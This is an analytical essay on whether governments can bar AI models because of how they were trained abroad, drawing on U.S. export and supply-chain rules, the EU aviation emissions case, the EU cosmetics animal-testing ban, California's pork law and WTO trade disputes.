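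The last two could reach most private users, but they share a weakness. The supply-chain order itself rests on the emergency powers act, which does not let the president block imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they halted Trump's first order against TikTok. A company that publishes open weights could argue that a file of numbers, available free to anyone, is also information. The government would probably answer that weights work more like software, and no court appears to have settled the point. A new statute would avoid this problem but could still face free-speech objections.

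Beijing called the DeepSeek order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" to defend its companies. The previous week, it had published its own proposals to restrict exports of certain advanced models, according to KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). MacCarthy adds that Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing a risk of American surveillance. If both governments continue, each will keep out the other's models for reasons unrelated to how they were trained.

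### What a test of training would add

None of these American measures depends on the training run. DeepSeek could train its next model under the strictest safety rules and the supply-chain order would still apply. If an American company stopped a dangerous run on a government's order, finished it in the Emirates and sold the model in Texas, the supply-chain order would not apply, because no foreign adversary owns, controls or directs the company.

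A process-based restriction, like the one the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act points towards, would first have to define which training runs it forbids. It could list halted runs by developer and date, or describe a type of run by the computation it used or the safeguards it lacked. A list is easier to apply, but a developer could evade it by renaming the project. Someone would then have to establish which run produced a given model. The carmakers' declarations offer a possible template. The seller would certify each year where and when it trained the model, on which chips and from which checkpoint, but inspecting the weights would not confirm these answers.

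The rule would also need to address models derived from a restricted one. The DeepSeek order extends to third-party services developed with the model, and such a provision is needed because developers build on one another's models. The National Law Review notes that the Emirati model K2 Think builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Singapore's national model SEA-LION moved to a Qwen base. Under an origin test, a regulator has to decide how much of a model must derive from Chinese models for it to count as Chinese. Under a process test, it would have to decide how much further training a model needs before it no longer counts as a product of the halted run, and the location of the company's headquarters would not settle that.

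Finally, the law would have to assign the burden of proof. American law presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. A similar presumption for AI models could exclude any model without training records, including many harmless open ones.

American law briefly contained a control that depended on how a model was trained. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required an export licence for the weights of advanced closed models, including those trained abroad in data centres built around American-origin AI chips. On that basis, the United States could have claimed authority over a training run in State B because of the hardware, even if nobody involved was American. But the rule governed where the weights could go, not whether anyone could sell the model in the United States. The Commerce Department never enforced it and removed the weights control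 in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms.

### How widely Americans use Chinese models

A ban on private use of Chinese AI models would affect many American companies. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service and that the delivery company DoorDash, the search company Perplexity, the coding application Cursor and the legal services firm Harvey also use Chinese models. Mint reports that the software companies Snowflake and Vercel use DeepSeek's models in their services.

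The larger figures are harder to interpret, because none of them measures American use directly:

- Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) passing through OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review. OpenRouter sends developers' requests to whichever model they choose. The figure leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those that run open weights on their own machines.
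- The analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom MacCarthy cites, put Chinese open models at more than a third of business use through OpenRouter. Companies may well be more cautious than the hobbyists and small developers who also use the service.
- Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on them. Both are worldwide counts. One team may download the same file hundreds of times, and many derivative models attract almost no users.
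- A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said in 2025 that there was an "80% chance" that American startups were using a Chinese open-source model. This was one investor's impression and not a survey.

Together, the figures make it likely that Chinese models are common among American startups and cost-conscious developers, but they don't show that most American businesses depend on these models.

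### Who complies when nobody imports the model

Open-weight models may have no seller under U.S. jurisdiction, in which case the U.S. government would have to regulate someone closer to the user than a developer in China.

MacCarthy proposes requiring distributors of open models, such as cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face, to ensure that a foreign model passes American safety certification before they host it. Independent auditors would test for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and the same standards would apply to American models. This is a condition on the product, so a Chinese developer could satisfy it, unlike the condition Kaspersky faced. The hosts are also few enough for a regulator to supervise.

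The proposal would work less well against a barred model, because the model might pass the safety tests. To keep it out, hosts would have to compare uploaded files with a list of forbidden ones, and anyone could defeat an exact comparison by fine-tuning the weights slightly. Users could also download the model from a foreign site. A ban could still bind companies that sell products in America, their cloud providers and government contractors, because they have business to lose.

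### Renting chips in another country

Some American rules are meant to influence AI training abroad by restricting access to the chips it needs. Export controls have for years kept the most advanced American AI chips from companies in China, but those companies could still rent time on them in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology.

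The Remote Access Security Act would change this. The bill, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would let the department require a licence when a foreign person uses controlled American technology over a network from another location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter, gave examples that included training models for automated cyberattacks or "systems that evade human oversight". The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it was still awaiting a Senate vote when the department acted on its own that November.

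This is closer to a condition on training than anything in the supply-chain rules. The bill's definition covers any foreign person and depends on how they use the chips, so the department could in principle refuse a licence for a particular run because it was dangerous. If a foreign developer tried to finish a halted run on rented American chips in State B, the United States could cut off its computing power before there was a finished model to bar from the American market. An American developer who did the same would fall outside the definition.

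Under the department's interim rule, in force since 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The control also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving such customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is needed when remote access is used to train models for those companies.

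The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 750 of them at full speed would take about five months to reach the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Chips run well below full speed in real training, so it would probably take closer to a year. The rule therefore allows small projects but makes training a frontier model below the limit slow.

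Critics of cloud controls object that customers will move to other suppliers. If only American cloud companies needed licences, a Chinese developer could rent the same Nvidia chips from a Malaysian operator. The November rule avoids this problem by covering the chips, whoever owns the data centre, but it cannot cover chips that contain no American technology. Data centre operators who want Chinese customers now have a reason to buy Chinese chips, and if enough do so, American companies will lose sales and the government will lose its influence over what the centres run. The demand for American chips in neighbouring countries suggests that Chinese developers did not regard the alternatives as equivalent. How long this preference lasts depends partly on how much business the controls push towards Chinese chipmakers.

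Under the rule, the department will also consider import restrictions or new licence requirements against countries that host the data centres if their governments tolerate evasion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). State B would then have a reason of its own to refuse the run. It is uncertain whether the department has this much authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The department now claims that its rules have covered such services since 2023.

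### The Fable 5 order

A government can also bar its own developers from supplying foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need an export licence before making its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models available to any foreign person. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use, only days earlier. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) attributes the order to reports that users could override the safeguards and generate cyberattacks. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell which users were American citizens, so it switched off access for everyone.

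On 26 June the department let a limited group of vetted users access Mythos 5. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. The government never published the letter in the Federal Register. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the disruption to its business. President Macron warned at the G7 summit that an American power to "turn off the switch" would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them.

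The letter took effect far more quickly than the Kaspersky investigation because it went to a company within reach of American officials, whose product depended on servers it controlled. It would have achieved much less against an open-weight model, since foreign users would already have had copies. Anthropic could still use the models internally and train their successors, so the letter restricted foreign customers but not the activity that produced the risk.

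The same power could matter before a model is finished. If State A halts a training run and the developer wants to continue from the latest checkpoint in State B, the developer has to move the weights across a border. State A can treat the transfer as an export and forbid it, without waiting for the finished model to be offered for sale in State A. The developer could still start again in State B from its code and data, unless export rules covered those too, and State A could not in practice enforce the order against a copy of the weights that had already left.

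## Foreign flights in the EU emissions trading system

An export licence controls something that crosses the border, such as a file of weights. In 2008 the EU went further and decided to charge foreign airlines for emissions their aircraft produced before reaching Europe. Its emissions trading system already capped the total emissions of power stations and factories and issued allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide, which companies could trade. Directive 2008/101 extended the system to aviation. From 1 January 2012, an airline had to surrender allowances for the whole of every flight that landed at or left an EU airport, including the part over other countries and the high seas.

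The system applied to any flight that landed at or took off from an EU airport, regardless of the airline's nationality. Flights that only crossed European airspace were not covered. Each airline dealt with a single member state for all its flights.

### One flight in numbers

*Air Transport Association of America and Others* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment on this rule, reproduces the formula for a flight's emissions. An airline multiplies the fuel the flight burns by an emission factor. To calculate the fuel burned, it takes the amount in the tanks after refuelling for the flight, subtracts the amount after refuelling for the next flight, and adds the fuel taken on for that next flight.

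Suppose an aircraft leaves New York for Paris with 60 tonnes of fuel and takes on 45 tonnes in Paris, bringing the tanks to 55. The flight burned 60 − 55 + 45 = 50 tonnes. At 3.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of jet fuel, it emitted 157.5 tonnes, so the airline owes about 158 allowances. If a tenth of the fuel was burned over the Union, about 142 of those allowances cover emissions over North America and the Atlantic.

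The cost was small at first, because the EU auctioned only 15% of the aviation allowances and gave most of the rest to airlines free. An airline that received 85% of its allowances free and bought the rest at €8 each, roughly the price in early 2012, would have paid about €190 for this flight, or less than €1 per passenger with 250 on board. According to AeroXplorer's *EU ETS Aviation Could Expand in 2029*, free allowances for airlines end in 2026. With no free allowances and an assumed price of €75 each, a flight with the same emissions would now cost about €11,800 if the system covered it.

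The airline had to report its own verified fuel figures, so the EU needed no help from American or Canadian authorities. If the airline surrendered too few allowances, it paid €100 for each missing tonne and still owed the allowances the following year. For the New York flight, the penalty would have been €15,750. As a last resort, a member state could ask the European Commission to ban the airline from operating in the Union, a far heavier sanction than losing one route.

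### The airlines go to court

In December 2009 the Air Transport Association of America and three of its members, American, Continental and United, challenged the British measures that implemented the directive. They argued that the EU was regulating flights over other countries' territory and the high seas. Only the EU's Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid, so the High Court in London referred the case to it.

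The judges first ruled out testing the directive against two treaties. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, forbids charges that a state imposes solely for the right to enter, leave or cross its territory. The judges concluded that it did not bind the EU, because only the member states are parties and they have kept some of the powers it covers. They found the aviation clause of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, too imprecise for a company to rely on.

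The judges did accept three rules of customary international law: each state has sovereignty over its own airspace, no state may claim the high seas, and everyone is free to fly over them. But because custom is less precise than a treaty, they would ask only whether the EU institutions had made "manifest errors" in applying it.

On 21 December 2011, eleven days before the rule took effect, the court upheld the directive. It reasoned that an aircraft at a European airport is physically in the Union and so falls under its "unlimited jurisdiction". The directive did not apply to the aircraft while it flew over Canada or the Atlantic. An airline came under it only by choosing to operate a route to or from the Union, and the EU may require companies that do business on its territory to meet its environmental criteria. The length of the whole flight affected only how many allowances the airline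 had to surrender.

The airlines also relied on the Open Skies Agreement, an aviation treaty between the EU and the United States. The treaty requires each side's airlines to obey the other's laws on the admission and departure of aircraft. The judges held that the directive was such a law, so this provision supported the EU. They also rejected the argument that the scheme was a fuel tax, which the treaty forbids.

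### What the judgment leaves open

The court's distinction between regulating a landing and counting the emissions that preceded it is coherent. An airline could break the directive only by failing to surrender allowances in Europe, and the directive did not prescribe a route over Greenland. The distinction matters less economically, because a charge on fuel burned over Canada gives an airline the same reason to save fuel there whether Canada or the EU collects the money.

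If landing in Paris puts an aircraft under the EU's unlimited jurisdiction, the judgment gives no clear reason why the EU could not also charge for the same aircraft's flight from Chicago to Denver the day before, or make landing rights depend on what the airline pays its staff in Texas. Most people would see a difference, since the flight to Paris is the service the airline supplies in Europe. The judges did not need to draw that line, but Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised them, had come closer to doing so by asking whether the facts had a sufficient link with the state regulating them.

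The standard of review made it easier for the court to avoid the question. The court found only that the EU institutions had made no obvious mistake about international law, which is weaker than finding that they were right. The court also did not decide whether the member states had broken the Chicago Convention, to which they are parties. The Transnational Litigation Blog observes that the court has used customary law to justify the reach of EU rules rather than to limit it, and calls its case law underdeveloped.

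The judges could have relied more heavily on effects, because carbon dioxide released over Canada also warms Europe. They noted briefly that pollution in the Union may originate partly outside it. Hadjiyianni (2019), in *The Court of Justice of the European Union as a Transnational Actor*, contrasts this brief mention with the court's open reliance on effects in competition cases such as Intel. But relying on effects would have made the Union's jurisdiction even harder to limit, since the emissions of a flight from Chicago to Denver warm Europe too.

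Counting a whole flight can also lead to double charging. If the United States had copied the rule, it and the EU would each have charged for all 157.5 tonnes. To avoid this, the directive allowed the Commission to exclude arriving flights if the country of departure took its own measures. The overlap could be much greater for AI, because a developer can sell one model in a hundred countries, and each of them could set conditions on the same training run.

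### An aircraft at the gate and a model on a foreign server

The argument from physical presence doesn't carry over to a developer that sells online access to a model on servers in State B, because EU officials have no equivalent of an aircraft to ground. The argument fits better if a cloud company stores a copy of the weights in a data centre in Frankfurt.

The court's other argument, that the EU may attach conditions to a commercial activity on its territory, applies more easily to AI models. On most ordinary views, selling online access to customers in the Union is an activity there, as the AI Act assumes. A court could probably uphold a condition on an online model, but it would have to accept the customer's location as a sufficient link, a question the court did not decide in the aviation case. The judges were more cautious about a digital service in the 2019 Google case. They noted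 that countries balance privacy and freedom of information differently, and let member states decide whether to order the removal of links worldwide.

A market-access condition on AI training would also cover more foreign conduct per sale than the emissions trading system does. An airline that lands in Europe once a year owes allowances for one flight, while a developer that sells to one European customer would have to account for the entire training run, even if nearly all its users are elsewhere. One could argue that every answer the customer receives depends on the whole run, just as every passenger who lands in Paris depends on the whole flight. That is a reasonable argument for letting regulators ask about the run, but a weaker one for a heavy sanction over a handful of sales.

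### Retaliation and retreat

After winning in court, the EU gave up most of what it had won. In February 2012, China's aviation regulator barred Chinese airlines from joining the scheme, or raising fares because of it, without government permission. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, complained that China was also holding up orders for its long-haul planes. The US Congress passed a law directing the Secretary of Transportation to bar American airlines from taking part whenever the secretary judged this to be in the public interest. An airline under such an order would have had to break either its own country's law or the EU's.

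President Obama signed the American law on 27 November 2012, about two weeks after the Commission announced a retreat. The EU "stopped the clock", limiting the system to flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* (2026) gives the official explanation that the EU wanted to help negotiations at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body. GreenAir News also cites international pressure. Both reasons are plausible, and the pause let the EU withdraw without conceding that its rule was unlawful.

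ICAO had made little progress before the European rule. In 2004 one of its committees found a dedicated emissions trading system for aviation unattractive and advised against pursuing it. Three years later, its assembly urged governments not to include other countries' airlines in their trading schemes without mutual agreement, and the European states entered a reservation. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The timing suggests that the European rule helped bring about this agreement, because governments that opposed the rule needed an alternative.

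The scheme they agreed on is much weaker. Airlines buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, and only for emissions above a baseline, which Mondaq puts at 85% of the 2019 level. If emissions on the routes it covers reached 110% of the 2019 level, airlines would have to offset 25/110, or about 23%, of their emissions. The New York flight would then need about 36 credits, compared with 158 allowances under the original EU rule. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026 and mandatory from 2027, though the least developed countries and small island states, among others, are exempt.

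### The proposal of July 2026

EU law required the Commission to assess CORSIA by 1 July 2026 and, if the result was negative, to propose widening the EU's own system again to cover flights that leave Europe. GreenAir News reports that the assessment considered whether the scheme was consistent with the Paris climate agreement and whether participating countries represented more than 70% of international aviation emissions. The Commission concluded that CORSIA had not met the criteria.

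In June, DLA Piper's *EU ETS expansion* (2026) described reports that the Commission would propose to cover all departing flights. The proposal of 17 July was narrower. From 2029 the system would apply to flights from the European Economic Area to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, and to private business jets on all routes. Commercial flights to Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would be covered, but those to the United States, China, India, Japan and Brazil would not. Arriving flights from most countries outside the European Economic Area would remain exempt.

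The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026), calls the radius a political choice. Citing officials who spoke to the Financial Times, it reports that the Commission's transport, industry and trade departments resisted the wider version because they feared retaliation and a loss of competitiveness. It also quotes the campaign group Transport & Environment's estimate that about 47% of European aviation emissions would stay outside the system.

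The radius also has a commercial reason. If the EU charged for all departures, a passenger from Paris to Singapore could avoid most of the charge by changing planes in Istanbul or Dubai, because only the first leg would count. This leakage would favour Turkish and Gulf airlines. Under the proposal, the EU would charge nothing for the direct flight but would charge for the first leg of the journey through Dubai. That protects European airlines but exempts the longest flights, which emit the most.

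The narrower proposal did not satisfy its opponents. ICAO (2026) objected that it would duplicate and undermine the only global measure. Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms* (2026) partly answers this objection by explaining that airlines would not have to pay twice for the same emissions. The Association of Asia Pacific Airlines welcomed the continued exemption of long flights but warned against "fragmented, extraterritorial climate measures" (TTR Weekly, *AAPA statement on emissions trading system*, 2026).

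The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal. It would extend the wider scope only until the end of 2032, when the Commission would assess CORSIA again. If CORSIA proved effective, the EU would return to charging only for flights within Europe. The existing pause expires on 31 December 2026, so the rules for 2027 and 2028 also depend on what the legislators agree.

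## Bans on selling cosmetics tested on animals and pork from confined pigs

Regulators can estimate an airline's emissions on the way to Europe from its fuel records, but they can't tell from a lipstick or a pork chop how anyone treated the animals involved. The EU still bans the sale of some cosmetics because of animal tests, and California bans the sale of pork from confined pigs. Courts have ruled on how each ban applies to conduct elsewhere.

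### The European ban on animal-tested cosmetics

The EU first banned animal testing within its own borders, for finished cosmetics from September 2004 and for their ingredients from March 2009, according to the European Commission. Companies could still have tested abroad and sold the products in Europe, so the EU added a marketing ban. It had postponed an earlier version of the marketing ban more than once, partly because it feared a challenge under world trade law.

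The marketing ban took effect in March 2009 for animal tests of most health effects, and on 11 March 2013 for tests of three of the hardest to study without animals: harm from repeated doses, harm to reproduction, and toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, processes and gets rid of a substance). The Commission had reported in 2011 that alternatives would not be ready in time, but the Union kept the deadline.

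The EU's cosmetics regulation bars companies from selling cosmetics whose ingredients have been tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation" (quoted in *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients v Secretary of State*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2016, case C-592/14). The main requirement is that the product be safe, which the company must show in a safety report before selling it. The company must also keep a product information file containing that report and data on any animal testing, including tests required by foreign law.

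Three European makers of ingredients had tested on animals outside the Union so that cosmetics containing those ingredients could be sold in China and Japan. Their trade association asked the High Court in London whether they would face criminal penalties for selling the same ingredients in Britain, then an EU member. EU Law Radar's *Case C-592/14, European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* summarises three readings of the ban:

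- The trade association argued that the companies had tested to meet Chinese and Japanese requirements, so the ban did not apply.
- The British government argued that the ban applied if a company relied on the test results to prove safety in Europe. The Commission had taken the same view in 2013.
- Animal protection groups argued that the ban applied whether or not the company needed the results in Europe.

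The High Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which adopted the second reading in September 2016. *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products containing ingredients* (2016), the court's press release, explains the reasoning. A test counts as done to meet the Regulation's requirements only if the company relies on its results in the safety report. If it does, it doesn't matter where the company ran the test or for which market. Otherwise companies could avoid the ban by testing abroad, which would weaken their incentive to develop methods that don't use animals.

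The place of testing is irrelevant because the ban depends on whether the company uses the results in a report that European law requires for sale in Europe. A British inspector who finds a rabbit study in the report doesn't have to decide whether the laboratory in Shanghai acted lawfully or establish what the company was planning at the time. According to FRA's *CJEU* (2016), Advocate General Bobek, whose advice the court largely followed, considered it irrelevant whether anyone could have foreseen a European sale when the test took place.

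### What the ruling leaves untouched

The ruling doesn't stop companies from testing on animals for other markets. Suppose a company tests a new preservative on rabbits in 2015 because China requires it, and proves its safety for Europe with cell cultures and existing data. It can sell the preservative in both markets, although the European file must disclose the rabbit tests. But if the company has no other evidence that the preservative doesn't harm reproduction, it can't rely on the rabbit study and can't sell the preservative in Europe. Bristows' *Cosmetics welcome on the EU market* (2016) describes this result as welcome because it keeps the European market open to products developed for sale elsewhere.

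The court's concern about circumvention could also have supported the animal protection groups' reading, which would have given companies a much stronger reason to stop testing abroad. But that reading would have excluded ingredients because of tests that contributed nothing to their sale in Europe. A company would have had to choose between selling in Europe and selling in any country that required the tests, even if its European safety report was complete without them. The court's reading stops companies from relying on animal tests to sell in Europe and leaves regulation of the tests to the countries where they happen.

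A second gap is inside the EU, where REACH, the general law on chemicals, can require animal tests to show whether a substance is safe for the workers who handle it. Symrise, a German manufacturer, challenged a demand for two such studies on an ingredient used only in cosmetics. In November 2023 the EU's General Court ruled against the company, in a judgment reproduced on lagen.nu. It held that the cosmetics rules protect people who use the product, while REACH also protects those who make it. The company might have to withdraw the product if the results cast doubt on its safety for users, but not simply because it had carried out the tests.

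Cruelty Free International's *We ask the European Commission to strengthen the EU ban* argues that this ruling "seriously compromised" the bans. The criticism is fair if the aim is to end animal testing for cosmetics, because European law can now require a test that its cosmetics rules would not accept as proof of safety. The European Commission's *Commission accelerates transition away from animal testing in chemical safety assessments* (2026) announced a plan in June to phase out animal tests of chemicals, partly in response to a citizens' petition on cosmetics.

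### Company practice and China's rules

Inspectors have found very few breaches of the EU ban on animal-tested cosmetics, and three successive Commission reports mention only six. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2016)599* (2016) describes the first, a product whose importer had to withdraw it and pay a fine. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)531* (2018) adds two, and the European Parliament's *Cosmetic products. Recast. "Cosmetics Regulation"* (2019) summarises the third report, which found three among hundreds of checks.

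This may mean that companies comply, but it is weak evidence about animal testing. Inspectors mostly read the product information files during routine checks, and no country reported an inspection programme dedicated to the bans. Some files contained only a supplier's declaration that no animal tests had taken place. One country told the Commission that long supply chains made such declarations hard to verify, and others had doubts about information on imports. The Commission also stopped publishing figures on cosmetics tests in the EU after 2013. Testing could therefore have fallen in Europe and risen elsewhere without these reports showing it.

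China used to require animal tests on imported cosmetics sold in its shops. In 2014 it dropped the requirement for ordinary products made in China, such as shampoo and make-up, and in 2021 it extended a conditional exemption to ordinary imports. Personal Care Insights' *Animal testing for cosmetics* reports that the exemption depends partly on the ingredients, and cites a warning from the campaign group PETA that a company can call itself cruelty-free in Europe while testing on animals for the Chinese market. New Zealand has a certification scheme that lets its brands sell in Chinese shops without the tests, according to Personal Care Insights' *EU pressured to uphold cruelty-free cosmetics amid regulatory revisions*.

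The European ban may have contributed to this change. It gave large cosmetics companies a reason to want one set of tests for all markets, and the EU spent more than €250 million on research into alternatives between 2007 and 2013. But China first relaxed its rules for domestic manufacturers, as part of a longer reform of its cosmetics law, while other countries were adopting bans of their own. The 2016 ruling also reduced the pressure on China because, as Citeline's *Landmark EU Ruling* noted at the time, companies did not necessarily have to choose between the EU and China. The ban deserves some credit for better testing methods and probably less for the Chinese reform.

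### California's rule on pork

The cosmetics ruling works because an ingredient can exist without its animal tests, so a company can leave the tests out of its report and still have a product to sell. A trained model can't exist without its training run. In this respect, a barred model is more like pork, which can't exist without the pig it came from.

California voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it forbids the sale in California of whole pork from a breeding pig, or its immediate offspring, if the pig was confined in a "cruel manner". This means the pig could not lie down, stand up, fully extend its limbs or turn around freely. Howe, a legal journalist, explains that in practice a sow needs at least 24 square feet (2.2 square metres), and that sellers break the law only if they know or should know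 that the meat doesn't qualify. The Washington Times (2023) reports that violators face a $1,000 fine and up to 180 days in jail.

California imports almost all its pork, so most of the farms affected are in other states, such as Iowa. The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation estimated that compliance would add about $13, or 9.2%, to the cost of producing a pig, and that converting sow housing nationally would require roughly $290 million to $350 million in capital. They also argued that meat companies cut up each pig and send the parts to many states, so farmers would have to change their barns even for meat sold elsewhere. The courts dismissed the case before trial, so no judge tested these figures. The justices assumed that the facts in the complaint were true and asked whether they would show a violation of the Constitution.

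### Why the extraterritoriality argument failed

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer that states may not obstruct this commerce even if Congress has passed no law. This principle, the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly prevents states from favouring their own businesses. The producers did not claim that California had done so, because its rule applied equally to Californian farms.

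The pork producers argued instead that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. This argument differs from the presumption that courts apply to federal statutes, which concerns what Congress meant. The producers relied on older cases. In one, New York had barred milk that dealers had bought in Vermont for less than New York's minimum price. In others, states had made liquor and beer companies promise not to charge less in neighbouring states.

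The Supreme Court rejected the argument in May 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the cases cited for it involved states trying to protect their own producers or secure an advantage for their own consumers, and that they did not forbid every law with effects in other states. He noted that in a national market many state laws influence conduct elsewhere, including tax, securities and environmental laws, and that companies selling in several states must normally obey the laws of each. He distinguished an earlier case about an Illinois law that directly regulated transactions in other states between parties with no connection to Illinois.

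None of the nine justices accepted the producers' near-automatic rule, and the four who dissented in part expressly agreed with Gorsuch on this point. Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, therefore declares the extraterritoriality doctrine dead, but not the dormant Commerce Clause as a whole.

### The separate opinions

The justices divided over the producers' second argument, which rested on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a court can strike down a state law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) records a 5–4 vote to affirm the dismissal, but the five did not agree on the reason.

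Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges could not weigh the cost of pork against a moral objection to cruelty. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could sometimes weigh such things, but that the producers had not described a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Barrett thought the producers had described one. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Samuel Alito, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought that judges could weigh the two sides and that the burden was substantial. He would have sent the case back to the lower court to weigh them.

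Six justices therefore accepted that courts could weigh burdens against benefits in a case like this, and five thought the producers had described a substantial burden. The producers still lost because only four held both views. National Review (2023) criticised the court for not agreeing on a narrower rule, that the dormant Commerce Clause forbids only discrimination against other states.

Kavanaugh also wrote separately that laws like Proposition 12 might violate other parts of the Constitution, including the clause that requires states to respect one another's laws. He imagined a state banning goods made by workers paid less than $20 an hour, or fruit picked by people in the country illegally. The Cattle Range's *Supreme Courts Upholds Proposition 12, Leaves Door Open for Future Challenges* (2023) describes his opinion as a possible roadmap for later cases.

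### Attempts to undo the result

Opponents have since challenged the law in court and in Congress. Iowa pork producers brought a new case arguing that Proposition 12 did discriminate, but the Supreme Court declined to hear it in June 2025. The following month, the Justice Department sued California over its egg rules, including those in Proposition 12, arguing that a federal egg inspection law overrode them.

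Members of Congress have proposed bills, including the Ending Agricultural Trade Suppression Act in 2023 and the Save Our Bacon Act in 2025, to stop states from setting conditions on how farmers in other states raise animals. Congress can do this by passing an ordinary law. The dormant Commerce Clause limits states when Congress has not acted, and Congress can make those limits stricter or looser.

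### What this means for state laws on AI

Suppose Illinois banned the sale of any AI model whose developer had skipped a specified safety test during training, and a company trained its model in Texas without the test. After *Ross*, the company could not defeat the law merely by showing that it influenced training in Texas. The law would be safest from challenge if it treated Illinois developers the same way and applied only when a model was sold or provided as a service in Illinois. A law that punished a company for training in Texas when it did no business in Illinois would look much more like the law that Gorsuch distinguished.

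The choice of trigger matters because some AI laws don't define the companies they cover by whether they sell in the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and requires them to publish safety information. Its definition of a developer doesn't depend on a sale in California. Nearly every such developer is based in California or has customers there, so it would be hard for one to claim no connection with the state.

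A developer could still claim that the burden outweighed the benefit, and might have a better case than the pork producers did. A meat company can pay to separate compliant pork from the rest, but a developer that serves every state from the same weights has no compliant portion to set aside for Illinois. However, protecting residents from cyberattacks or dangerous chemical instructions is a more conventional local benefit than preventing cruelty to pigs in Iowa. The state would need evidence that the required test made the model safer, and objecting only to how the company trained it would be a much weaker argument.

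The federal government is the larger threat to state conditions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. *Ross* makes that argument harder to win if it rests only on effects in other states. If Congress passed a law overriding state AI rules, *Ross* would not protect them.

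*Ross* also concerned trade between American states. If Illinois barred a model because a company had finished training it in the Emirates, courts would apply the stricter rules on foreign commerce. Following a 1979 case about California's taxes on Japanese shipping containers, they would ask whether the law prevented the United States from speaking with one voice when dealing with other countries.

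## The American shrimp ban and the tests of world trade law

A pork producer in Iowa can challenge California's law in an American court, but a government that objects to another country's import ban usually turns to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have agreed to limit barriers to each other's goods and services. A panel of trade experts hears the complaint, and until 2019 the losing side could appeal to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body. That body's best-known ruling on whether a country may refuse imports because of how they were made concerned an American ban on shrimp.

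### Turtles, trawlers and certificates

Shrimp trawlers drag nets, and sea turtles caught in them drown because they can't surface to breathe. A turtle excluder device is a grid inside the net that lets shrimp through and steers turtles out of an opening. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its own trawlers to use the device, or to keep their tows short, in areas where many turtles were dying.

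Two years later Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught with technology that might harm the turtles. The WTO's *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the Appellate Body's report on the dispute, describes two ways for a country to escape the ban. The State Department could certify that the country's fishing posed no threat to turtles, or that its programme and the rate at which its trawlers caught turtles were both comparable to those of the United States. Congress also told the department to negotiate turtle treaties with other fishing nations.

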